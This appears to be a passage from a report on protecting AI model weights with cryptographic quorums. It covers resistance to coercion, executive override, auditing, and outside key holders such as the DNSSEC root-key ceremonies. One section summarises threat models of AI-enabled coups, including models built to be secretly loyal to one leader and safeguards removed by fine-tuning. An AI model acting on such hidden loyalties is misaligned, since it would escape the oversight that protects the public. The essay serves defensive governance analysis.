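Governments can also put pressure on a company without ordering anything. Before the directive, Anthropic and the Defense Department had argued over using AI models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government then designated the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic sued. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by a British defence think tank, describes the government as willing to use economic coercion against its own AI companies, and argues that a company with this designation has little leverage to refuse officially voluntary requests. Such pressure affects every share holder whose salary and stock depend on the company, even if nobody threatens them personally.

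Some resistance to governments may be undesirable, because a key that no government could ever compel anyone to hand over would defeat legitimate orders as well as abusive ones. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair process set out in law, and it objected that this order did not meet that standard. Arranging for a court to hear the case before anyone hands over a key is easier to defend than trying to put the weights beyond the reach of the law.

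### Silent alarms

A duress signal lets someone appear to cooperate while secretly raising an alarm. In the simplest version, each person has a normal password and a panic password. Clark and Hengartner, in *Panic Passwords*, show that this is secure only under very narrow assumptions about the attacker. A coercer who knows about the system can keep demanding passwords until the victim has revealed both. Or the coercer can demand both at the start and choose one at random, so the victim no longer controls which one is entered.

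A quorum makes an alarm a little more likely. If a coercer captures one officer and two executives and picks at random between each person's two passwords, the chance of avoiding all three alarms is one in eight. But if the passwords unlock shares that the coercer can copy, they can try all eight combinations on the encrypted file at leisure. The shares therefore have to stay inside devices that limit attempts and report any use of a panic password. *Duress Detection for Authentication Attacks Against Multiple Administrators* (Stefanov and Atallah, 2010) studies silent alarms for systems with several administrators, and assumes that the coercer knows about the alarm and will demand both passwords.

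If the device raises an alarm but also releases the true share, the alarm comes too late to protect model weights, because the company can't recall a copy. The device could send a false share instead, but then the rebuilt key won't open the file, and the coercer learns of the deception almost at once, while the person responsible is still captive.

Deniable encryption tries to solve this by having the panic password reveal something harmless and plausible. *Can the Government Compel Decryption?* (2022) analyses an idealised version and concludes that, under its proposed legal test, a court could make someone enter a password but could not stop them from choosing the panic one. That test differs from earlier legal approaches, so a share holder could not safely rely on this conclusion. A decoy is also harder to make for a model than for a folder of documents. A smaller model could replace the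 real one, but the coercer could compare its answers to hard questions with those from the company's public service.

All of these signals work only if someone outside the coercer's control receives the alarm and can act on it. If a government has coerced the whole company, the alarm goes to people under the same order. Using a panic password convincingly while frightened also takes practice. Only three of the 77 papers that Becerra Sanchez and colleagues surveyed included a user study, so there is little evidence of how well people would manage.

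### Waiting periods

A company could also add a delay. After a quorum approves a request, the system might notify all 12 share holders and release the key 48 hours later unless someone cancels. A criminal who has threatened an officer and two executives would then have to keep control of them for two days and stop the other nine from noticing or acting.

Secret sharing can't enforce the delay, just as it can't enforce a veto based on objections, so the company has to seal the shares in devices that do. It must also ensure the coerced people can't change the devices' clocks, shorten the waiting period or switch off the notifications.

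Anyone who can cancel a request can block access. If any one of the 12 can cancel alone, a coercer who wants to lock the company out needs to control only one person. Requiring two people from different departments to cancel makes this harder, but it also gives a coercer a better chance of silencing everyone who would object.

A state can easily wait out a 48-hour delay. The delay is useful against a government only if the company can use the time to get a court to intervene and the order doesn't forbid it from telling anyone. The delay also does nothing about models that are already running. In June, Anthropic announced that it was removing access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the day it received the directive.

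### Holders in several countries

Spreading shares across borders assumes that each government can coerce only the people within its reach, which is less true when governments cooperate. If shares are held in three countries and any two can rebuild the key, two governments acting together can open the weights. If the company fears that any two governments might cooperate, it needs shares in five countries and a rule that requires any three. Two captured countries would then be too few to rebuild the key, and the other three could still rebuild it.

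Coercion through a common employer is harder to prevent. The US government might have no direct power over a British member of the safety staff in London, but it could order the American parent company to tell that person to enter their share. Being in London helps only if the person is willing to disobey the employer and British law protects them when they do. A company that wants this protection should put the right to refuse in the employee's contract before any order arrives, and check that its American managers can't use the share remotely.

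## Can executives override a cryptographic quorum?

Executive override means using a senior position to defeat, replace or bypass a required approval. A chief executive may be able to override a quorum without threatening anyone, because the job includes the power to give orders, hire and dismiss people, reorganise teams and propose policy changes, all of which can affect who approves a request.

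Suppose a company uses the safety-team rule, with three security officers, five executives and four safety staff. The chief executive, who is one of the five, wants a copy of the weights on a private machine. A security officer and another executive agree, but all four safety staff refuse. The chief executive could then try any of these:

| Route | What the split key does | What signed records could show |
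|---|---|---|
| Order a holder to approve | Prevents access if all four safety staff still refuse | Who approved, but not who gave the order |
| Replace a holder | Delays access until the replacement has a working share | When the company issued the new share |
| Dissolve the team | Keeps the file locked unless a willing person gets a safety share | Who received the team's shares |
| Change the rule and issue a new key | Prevents access to files encrypted under the old rule, but not to future models | Who approved the change |
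| Use another copy | Nothing | Little, if the copy is on a system without logs |
| Claim an approval that nobody gave | Prevents the claim from opening the file | That no signed approval exists |

The last column assumes that holders also sign each request, and that the company stores the signatures where the chief executive can't delete them.

### Ordering or replacing a share holder

The chief executive could order an administrator to skip a check enforced by approval software. If the key is split, the order has to go to someone on the safety team who holds a share of it, and that person is more likely to understand the risks. But employees normally have to follow reasonable instructions, and the person holding the share may not know whether this order is an exception. The company should state in writing that nobody can instruct people who hold key shares how to decide.

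Pay can also make it harder for key-share holders to refuse. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) described exit agreements under which former OpenAI staff could lose their vested equity if they criticised the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's equity and that the provision should never have been in its documents. The agreements covered speech, not approvals, but a key-share holder with most of their savings in company stock might worry that refusing an approval could also put that stock at risk.

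Dismissing the safety staff doesn't give the chief executive their key shares. If all four leave and nobody else has the safety number (3 in the toy example), their departure doesn't help the officers and executives recover the key.

It would be easier to add someone to the team. Any of the four could pass the number to a new colleague, perhaps routinely in the newcomer's first week. One compliant newcomer would then satisfy the rule, even if the original four all refused. If the rule required two safety approvals, the chief executive would need two such newcomers. A majority rule would require five, since four out of eight is not a majority. A majority rule is therefore harder to defeat by hiring, though the company has to issue new shares with a higher threshold as the team grows.

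In the Saturday Night Massacre of 20 October 1973, President Richard Nixon went from one Justice Department official to the next until one obeyed his order to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Cox had demanded tapes of Nixon's conversations. Attorney General Elliot Richardson refused to dismiss him and resigned. The deputy attorney general, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and left. The next in line, Solicitor General Robert Bork, dismissed Cox that evening. Richardson and Ruckelshaus had encouraged Bork to stay so that somebody would be left to run the department.

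Nixon needed only one official's signature to dismiss special prosecutor Archibald Cox, and the power to sign passed automatically to the next official in line, so two refusals delayed the dismissal by only a few hours. A key share that passes automatically to a deputy would give an executive the same way around a refusal.

The refusals helped turn the dismissal into a public scandal. Nixon had to accept a new special prosecutor, Leon Jaworski, and agree not to dismiss him without the consensus of congressional leaders. Jaworski won access to the tapes in the Supreme Court, and Nixon resigned in August 1974. A scandal would be a weaker remedy if the executive had wanted model weights, because the executive would have had a copy from the night of the dismissal.

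### Dissolving the team

A rule that requires the safety team's approval depends on the company keeping a safety team. OpenAI has reorganised its safety work several times. In 2024 it disbanded the team responsible for keeping highly capable AI under human control, after key members left. In July 2026, Chen reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that an executive in charge of both research and safety would take over the head of safety's role.

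In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. According to an 18 August update to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson denied this, saying that the team still existed and that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its story. In both accounts, senior staff in existing teams handle the separate risks, and nobody appears to have lost a job. OpenAI therefore reorganised the work, but whether it disbanded the team is still in dispute.

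In October, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the three accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. The company replied that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, an evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni had shared material with other companies after taking care to remove sensitive details.

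The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company must be able to dismiss a key-share holder who leaks secrets, but outsiders can't easily tell a real leak from a pretext. The three researchers also feared that OpenAI's statements about them would discourage others from disagreeing openly, which could happen even if its reasons were good.

No public evidence shows that any of these people or teams could block access to weights, so OpenAI's leaders did not override a quorum in any of these cases. But a safety team's managers, duties and members can change within a few months.

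If a company breaks up its safety team, the old shares still work. The four holders might move to product teams and report to managers who want the next launch to go ahead. The access structure would be the same, but the safety and product compartments would no longer be independent in practice. If the company destroys the shares, it loses access to the weights. It should therefore decide in advance who inherits the shares and who must approve the transfer.

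### Changing the rule or using another copy

One advantage of a cryptographic quorum over approval software is that changing the written policy does not change the encrypted file. If the company drops the safety team from the policy, it still needs either the old quorum or an unencrypted copy of the weights to encrypt them under the new quorum.

The next model has no such protection, because whoever sets up its encryption can choose a different rule. Executives who lose an argument over one model could leave the safety team out of the quorum for its successor. The company can prevent this by building the existing quorum's public key into the approved training program, so that it always encrypts new weights under the existing rule. Changing the key would then require approval from the software-update quorum.

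A company may also want a service that re-encrypts its old files whenever the rule changes. The service would need the key, so anyone who can change the rule can gain access to the weights. Suppose the safety-team rule governs access but the base rule governs changes. An officer and two executives can't open the weights directly, but they can vote to remove the safety team and then open them.

The real access structure therefore includes every group that can change the rule as well as every group that can open the weights. In this company, letting the base rule govern changes brings back the 182 groups that the safety-team rule was supposed to exclude. To avoid this, the company has to let a group change the rule only if that group can already open the weights under it.

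A cryptographic quorum can't stop a chief executive who can get a readable copy of the model from a running cluster, a research checkpoint or an old backup. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on hidden tampering with AI systems, warns that senior leaders often have authority to override security controls and can justify unusual access. Security staff would probably question an engineer who asked for an unlogged copy, but might assume that a chief executive had a good reason. The company should keep a list of every readable copy and make no exceptions to its access rules based on rank.

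### Claiming that someone approved

An executive might also tell colleagues that a required approval has already been given. Two people who worked with Altman at OpenAI have described disputes of this kind.

In winter 2022, Sam Altman told OpenAI's board that a safety committee the company shared with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal. Helen Toner, then a director, later learned that the committee had approved only one. Altman also did not tell the board that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also testified about the Indian release in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to the news site NeuronFeed.

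Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave sworn evidence in the same lawsuit. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that, in a video shown in court on 6 May, she said Altman had once told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no". The news site TokenFeed adds that Murati contacted the general counsel and made sure the model went to the safety board anyway.

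In May 2024, Toner made the wider allegation that Altman had withheld information from the board and sometimes lied to it. OpenAI did not respond when Fortune asked about this. Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that a law firm's review had concluded that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The story of the three enhancements comes from insiders, and some of Altman's critics had been involved in his brief dismissal in 2023. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers used testimony from Murati, Toner and others to attack Altman's credibility. These are reasons to treat both accounts with caution, but the accounts are specific, and Murati gave hers under oath.

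A split key is a good defence against false claims of approval, because nobody has to decide whether to believe them. If a safety committee holds part of the key, an executive who says the committee agreed still doesn't have that part. A split key would automate the kind of check Murati made by asking the general counsel whether a claim was true.

A key quorum might not have helped with GPT-4, though, because the enhancements were changes to an existing model and the test in India depended on what Microsoft could already run. A software-update quorum would have been more useful if the committee had signed each enhancement separately. Directors with access to the records could then have seen that there was one signature instead of three, without asking the chief executive.

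### How auditors look for management override

Accountants call this problem management override of controls. International and American auditing standards treat it as a risk at every company, because the managers who run the controls can tell their staff to ignore them. Auditors must look for signs of it even where the controls seem to work well. They test journal entries (the individual records that make up the accounts), check managers' estimates for bias, and ask whether unusual transactions had a genuine business purpose.

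An auditor could examine a quorum in much the same way. If the machines rebuilt the key 42 times in a year but the share holders signed only 41 requests, one decryption needs explaining. The auditor could also list every new share, reset device and change to the approved programs, and look more closely at any from late at night, just before a launch or soon after a refusal. The auditor should report directly to the board, since the chief executive may have overridden the controls.

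An audit that finds false accounts months later is still useful because the company can correct them. Finding out late that someone has taken the model weights is less useful, so auditing access to the weights helps mainly because it may discourage executives from trying to take them.

### When the company's leaders are the threat

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that the leaders of AI companies could one day use their models to seize political power. In the past, even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse to help. AI systems that could replace these people would remove that limit. A leader with sole access to such systems could use them to plan a coup, break into military computers or design new weapons. The leader could also have them build the next generation of AI to be secretly loyal to one person, and that generation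 would then pass the loyalty on to its successors.

The argument is about AI that surpasses top human experts in these fields, and it includes no estimate of how many leaders would try. Davidson and colleagues think the most plausible cases would start with someone who wanted a more moderate amount of power.

A chief executive could demand to use the company's best model without restrictions or monitoring, arguing that this would save time or reduce legal risk, and employees would find it hard to stop this. If AI later took over the research, few other people might need access. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies use their own models, describes a similar scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to an unreleased system.

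Davidson and colleagues want companies to design their security to withstand even the most senior insiders, and make several proposals:

- **Unguarded models:** Staff would reach models without the usual safeguards only through an interface that logs and monitors their use, or with permission from several people. Better still, the company would not train such models, or would make them only for particular tests and delete them afterwards.
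- **Divided work:** Different teams would handle different stages of a model's development, and several people would review all the code.
- **Fingerprints:** The company would calculate a fingerprint of the weights straight after training and store it in several safe places, so that it could detect later changes.

A fingerprint can't reveal a hidden loyalty that was already in the model when training ended, so the company also needs the divided teams and outside audits. Fine-tuning is another weak point, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge, because research staff do it often and could use it to remove a model's safeguards.

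A key quorum would only partly constrain executives. An executive who can send requests to an unguarded model that is already running doesn't need the weights. But requiring people who hold key shares to approve each new place where a model runs would preserve the need for other people's cooperation, which automation might otherwise remove. That benefit disappears if the company gives the shares to AI agents that obey the chief executive.

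Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader might remove these protections. They answer that removing a protection other people have come to rely on takes effort and attracts opposition. They also expect that many leaders would not look for a way to seize power but might take one that was already open. This seems plausible, though nobody has good evidence on how such leaders would behave. Their argument favours putting a quorum in place early, before anyone has a reason to want it gone.

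### The case for letting executives decide

There are good arguments for executive authority. Directors and senior executives have legal duties to the company. Shareholders can sue them or vote directors out, and regulators can hold them responsible for what the company does. Nobody elects safety researchers, and there is usually much less law governing how they use a veto. If four employees can block a decision and the company suffers for it, the directors and executives will still be blamed.

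Share holders can also misuse a veto. They might hold out for more pay, block a rival team's project, or act for a competitor or a government. Staff also will not always act as a check on the chief executive. OpenAI's board was legally responsible for supervising Altman, the chief executive, and dismissed him in November 2023. Nearly all of the company's employees then signed a letter threatening to quit unless he returned, and the board reversed its decision.

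Emergencies are a weaker objection than they first appear. Switching off a dangerous model doesn't require anyone's key share. A company may sometimes need to decrypt weights quickly, for instance to restore a service after a fire, but involving the safety team adds little delay. If each share holder independently had an 80% chance of answering within an hour, the company would get the approvals it needs in that hour 98.5% of the time under the base rule and 98.4% under the safety-team rule. If the chance fell to 30% at night, the figures would be 31% and 24%, so the company would need people on call under either rule.

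The accountability argument is stronger for business decisions than for access to weights. Executives should generally decide which products to sell, but a chief executive rarely needs a personal copy of a model, and a lawsuit won't recover a copy that has been taken. A narrow veto over where the company may decrypt its weights would interfere little with executives' proper work.

The company can also let the board overrule the safety team without giving the chief executive the same power. The rule would then be "one security officer and two executives, and either one member of the safety staff or four of the seven directors". To set this up, the dealer also splits the safety number among the directors so that any four of them can rebuild it. A captured or obstructive safety team could no longer lock the company out permanently, but the chief executive would have to persuade a majority of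 the board to overrule it. The directors still could not open the weights by themselves, because they would need the officer and the executives.

### Making an override slow and visible

The people who can change the approval rule should also have to approve any change to the list of share holders, since adding a compliant member to the safety team has the same effect as weakening the rule. Under the safety-team rule, at least one existing member would have to approve each new member. The company could require two or three members to approve, so that one member under pressure couldn't let in several others.

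Share holders also need some protection against dismissal. A regulation allowed the attorney general to remove Cox as special prosecutor only for "extraordinary improprieties". A federal judge ruled in November 1973 that his dismissal had been illegal, but Cox did not return to the job. Protection is more useful if it applies beforehand, for example by requiring a board committee to approve any share holder's dismissal.

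The company still has to act quickly if it suspects that someone who holds a key share is a thief. It can let managers suspend a share immediately but make them wait before a replacement's share starts to work. Immediate suspension is safe because it never creates a new authorised group, as long as the quorum rule stays the same, so a chief executive can't gain access by suspending people who refuse. Replacement needs the delay because adding someone can create such a group.

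The wait could be 30 days, because a company seldom needs someone new to hold a share urgently. That is much longer than the two days that might be enough to defeat a kidnapper. The same delay could apply to changes to the rule. If an emergency left the safety team unable to act, the directors could use their own shares in the meantime.

During those 30 days the system should automatically notify every director, without going through the chief executive. The notice should list new and suspended share holders, proposed changes to the rule, and any use of a recovery copy, and should quote the existing share holders' objections. A chief executive who wanted to add a compliant member to the safety team on 1 March would then have to defend the appointment to the directors until 31 March. Independent directors would have time to stop it, but directors who depend on the chief executive may do nothing.

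## Would it help if people outside the company held shares?

A chief executive who can't persuade the safety team may be able to replace it, and may have friends on the board. Someone who works for another organisation is harder to replace. Suppose the company splits the key so that rebuilding it also requires a number that only an outsider holds. If the outsider refuses to provide it, the chief executive can't order an employee to do so instead, because no employee has the number.

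Requiring an outsider's approval on top of the existing ones gives the outsider a veto but no way to open the weights alone, since they would still need a security officer, two executives and a member of the safety staff. The extra requirement can't make the key easier to steal, because any group that meets the new rule would also have met the old one. But if the outsider could stand in for the safety team, a thief who couldn't win over the safety staff could try the outsider instead.

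### What makes an outsider independent

Working elsewhere doesn't by itself make someone independent. If the chief executive chooses the outsider and renews the contract every year, the chief executive can effectively dismiss the outsider by not renewing it. A committee of independent directors could instead appoint the outsider for several years, and the company could make removal as difficult as changing the approval rule.

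An outsider who earns a large part of their income from the company has a reason to please it, while an unpaid volunteer may not want to spend hours on each request. A modest flat fee that doesn't depend on the outsider's decisions is probably the best compromise.

Outsiders also know less about the company than its employees do, so a false description of a request is more likely to fool them. An outsider needs information from a source other than the requester even more than a safety reviewer does.

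The company might also sue an outsider for refusing. A refusal that delays a launch could cost the company millions of dollars, and the threat of a lawsuit might be enough to change the outsider's mind. The contract could protect refusals made in good faith while leaving the outsider liable for selling or lending the share.

### The internet's root key

Outsiders have helped to control one of the internet's most important keys, the root key signing key, since 2010. The Domain Name System turns names such as example.com into the numerical addresses of computers. DNSSEC adds digital signatures to this system so that software can check that nobody has altered the answers. These signatures form a chain that starts with the root key signing key. PTI operates the key and publishes the rules for it under the name IANA. PTI is an affiliate of ICANN, which coordinates internet names.

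PTI uses the key at ceremonies, about four times a year, in guarded facilities in Virginia and California. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) records the latest one, on 12 November, which produced signatures for the first quarter of 2027. Planning begins six months ahead. This works because each ceremony normally covers three months, during which the company Verisign can sign the root zone daily without gathering anyone. An AI company could likewise ask outsiders to approve a program for three months instead of consulting them at every server restart.

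IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 21 outsiders in active roles. Fourteen are cryptographic officers, seven for each site, and the other seven hold recovery shares. PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) requires at least seven people to activate the device that holds the signing key:

- a ceremony administrator and an internal witness, who enter the safe room together
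- two safe controllers, who each know the combination to a different safe
- three of the site's seven cryptographic officers

Each site's seven officers live in different countries, so no government could capture three of them at home. But they all travel to the United States for ceremonies.

PTI chose these combinations to keep the chance of finding a colluding group below one in a million, assuming that 5% of trusted people are dishonest. Without the officers, the chance would be about one in 11,000, if two people can fill each of the four other positions and people are dishonest independently of one another. The chance that at least three of the seven officers are dishonest is about one in 270, so including them lowers the overall chance to about one in three million. The officers matter even more if the operator's management corrupts its whole staff, because they are then the only check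 left.

### Who controls the safe

These numbers overstate the officers' control. Each officer has a metal key to a deposit box in one of the operator's safes. The box contains a smartcard, and any three officers' cards can activate the signing device. According to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022), opening a box also requires a guard key, which the ceremony administrator keeps. The PIN on the cards is no obstacle, because IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets it to 11223344 for every card.

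Everything needed to use the signing key is therefore in the operator's buildings, and only locked boxes keep the operator from the cards. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) allows staff to drill the boxes, on film, if the officers are unavailable and there is no time to wait for them or their keys. If the facilities are closed too, the operator can create a temporary signing key elsewhere and publish it as the new key to trust. The procedure has no separate rule for officers who are available but refuse, so an operator determined to go ahead might treat them as unavailable.

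The recovery shares are closer to what an AI company would need. Seven outsiders each keep a share in a nearby bank deposit box or somewhere similar, and any five can rebuild the key that decrypts a backup of the signing key. The operator keeps the encrypted backup, so neither the operator nor the outsiders can restore the signing key alone. Two of the seven live in the United States, and it would take three to block a recovery. Each holder must prove every year that they still have their share, and an AI company could easily copy this check.

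The US government considered a stronger design in 2008. In a diagram called *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, several organisations would each have held a fragment of the signing key itself, so drilling boxes in one building would not have been enough.

The operator also chooses the outsiders. According to IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*, it selects them from volunteers and screens them with help from ICANN's human resources department. Employees of PTI, ICANN and Verisign can't serve. Representatives receive no salary but can ask for airfare, accommodation and a stipend. The operator can dismiss an officer who attends no ceremony in a year, and can retire one who has served more than five. It retires at most one long-serving officer per ceremony, so replacing three at one site this way would take about a year.

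IANA asks representatives to complete an agreement, but under its 2022 procedure they are "not contractually bound" to fulfil their duties. That presumably makes it hard to sue a representative who doesn't show up. But a committee of PTI and ICANN representatives can amend the rules without the officers' approval. The officers depend on the operator for their position, though not for their income.

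### When the outsiders couldn't travel

In February 2020, a lock on one of the operator's safes failed the day before a ceremony. *Root KSK Management in 2020* (Davies, 2020) describes how workers spent about 20 hours over two days drilling the safe open as the officers' flights home approached. The ceremony took place four days late.

The pandemic was a harder test because the next ceremony was due in April and the officers couldn't safely fly in. The operator considered drilling open their deposit boxes, as it had once done for two officers who resigned. In a mailing-list reply to the proposals, Myasoedov (2020) warned that using the credentials without the officers present would "shatter confidence" in the model.

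Four of the seven officers sent their credentials to four staff members in the Los Angeles area, with the approval of ICANN's Board. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* explains that only seven people would be in the facility and everyone else would take part remotely. Anyone could watch online, and the officers could interrupt over a private video call. The ceremony also produced nine months of signatures instead of three, to avoid another ceremony that year.

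The ceremony succeeded, and there is no sign that anyone misused the key. But that day the operator's staff had everything they needed to use it, and the officers could interrupt only if staff listened to them. An AI company would face the same temptation in an emergency, and its outsiders might well agree to hand over their shares.

Davies called the worldwide dispersal of roles "basically your worst enemy" when recovering from this kind of threat. Davies also explained that the operator mainly guards against undetected access, because it can replace the signing key if it discovers a break-in. That reasoning doesn't apply to model weights, because a company can't make stolen weights useless by issuing new ones. An outsider's share of a weight key should therefore be kept somewhere the company can't drill open, even if the drilling is filmed.

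### A lost key at the cryptologists' election

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, the main academic society for cryptographers, could not read the result of its election. It had used Helios, an online voting system that encrypts the votes. Three members of the election committee acted as trustees, each holding part of the key material, and a decryption share from all three was needed to reveal the result.

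One of the trustees, Moti Yung, lost his private key and couldn't produce his share. The association's statement, reposted in *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025), called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". The other two trustees still had their keys but couldn't complete the decryption without his, so the association had to hold the election again. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) reports that the association changed the rule so that any two of the three trustees could decrypt the result.

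The association had required all three so that no two trustees could collude to read the votes. heise online's *WTF* remarks that the cryptographers evidently considered this a much greater risk than locking themselves out. The new rule protects against a lost key but lets two trustees read the votes together. A commenter on Schneier's blog suggested having five trustees and requiring three, so that no two could read the votes and two keys could be lost.

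The association lost only some time, because its members could vote again. An AI company that lost its only copy of a model's weights would have to repeat the training, so its access to the weights should never depend on a single outsider who could lose a share.

### How many outsiders to ask

Outsiders are also likely to be harder to reach than employees. Suppose a company requires three outsiders to approve a request, and each is reachable 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of reaching all three is 0.95³, or about 86%. If any two of the three are enough, the chance of reaching at least two is 0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05, or about 99%.

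The difference matters over a year. With 200 requests, the company would fail to reach enough outsiders about 29 times under the first rule, but only once or twice under the second. The second rule makes collusion easier, though. The last column below uses the earlier illustrative figure of a 1% chance that each person is corrupt:

| Outside approvals required | Chance of reaching enough people | Chance that enough are corrupt |
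|---|---|---|
| Three of three | 86% | One in a million |
| Two of three | 99.3% | One in 3,400 |
| Three of five | 99.9% | One in 100,000 |

Three of five is the best of these if the company can find five suitable people. Two of three is reasonable when the outsiders' approval is required in addition to the internal approvals, because someone who corrupted two outsiders still couldn't open the weights without the internal approvals.

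The pandemic showed that outsiders can all become unreachable at once. If there is a 1% chance of that happening, no rule that requires an outsider's approval can work more than 99% of the time, however many people the company adds. Sealed devices that let outsiders approve from home would help during travel bans, but less so during a widespread internet failure.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

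The Trust is an obvious candidate to hold a share at Anthropic. It must already approve some risk decisions, and its power to appoint directors should make it harder for the chief executive to pressure it. But Anthropic's published rule for access to weights gives the Trust no vote.

A required share would give the Trust a veto over access. It would suit rare decisions, such as sending weights to a new partner, better than daily work. Anthropic could divide the Trust's share among several trustees so that one illness or lost device wouldn't lock the file.

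The company would still have to decide who can remove trustees or change the Trust's powers. Trustees would also need technical advice from someone other than the executives.

### Embedded evaluators

Outside evaluators know much more about the models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR, a non-profit evaluator, assessed the risks of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models.

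Anthropic has since given six METR staff closer access, similar to an employee's. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

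These are powers to inspect and publish, not to veto. An evaluator who learned of a dangerous request could object and might later publish a report that embarrassed the company, but could prevent the decryption only by holding a required key share.

Even so, evaluators are probably the wrong people to hold shares. An evaluator that approved access to the weights would later have to judge whether its own approvals were sound. PTI avoids this conflict by barring its auditors from the group that controls the root key. Evaluators also need a company's cooperation for their next assessment, which gives them a reason not to refuse its requests for access too often.

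Giving outsiders access to a model also creates security risks. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), which drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts and had support from Google, lists model theft, stolen credentials and lingering access among the risks of outside evaluation. An evaluator's access can range from sending questions to a model to examining its full weights. Someone who only holds a key share needs no access to the model, so a company can limit its exposure by having different people evaluate the model and hold the shares. Anthropic's embedded METR staff, for instance, could advise trustees who held shares.

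### Regulators and foreign partners

A regulator is harder for a company to dismiss, underpay or sue than any private outsider. Today's government evaluators have much weaker powers than a key share would give them, because testing a model gives them no control over its decryption. Hurel and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models over two years, and that its American counterpart tests models under voluntary agreements.

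A regulator with a required share could block a new decryption just by failing to answer. In June 2026, without such a share, the US government had to issue a directive to restrict Anthropic's models, and Anthropic could object to it in public. Officials with a share might also use it in an unrelated dispute, such as the one between Anthropic and the Defense Department over surveillance and weapons. The law giving the regulator a share would need to set deadlines, require written reasons and allow a quick appeal to a court.

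A regulator's share also wouldn't protect the weights from the regulator's own government. If officials could compel the company's staff to use their shares, they would only have to add the regulator's. The company should at least not let the regulator's approval replace an internal one, since the government would then have fewer people to compel.

A foreign partner, such as another country's safety institute or a university, would be less exposed to pressure from the company's home government. But it might consider its own government's interests, and it would need sensitive information to judge requests. The home government could also forbid the partner from taking part, perhaps through an order like the June directive, and the company would then be locked out if the partner's share were required.

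An AI company could limit each outsider's power by dividing the outside number among the three kinds of holder. Suppose Anthropic gave shares of that number to the Trust, an American regulator and a British partner, and required any two of them to approve a request. Neither government could then block a request alone, and if an American order stopped the British partner from taking part, the other two holders could still act. But the Trust couldn't block a request alone either, and the American government might be able to compel both the Trust and the regulator to approve one.
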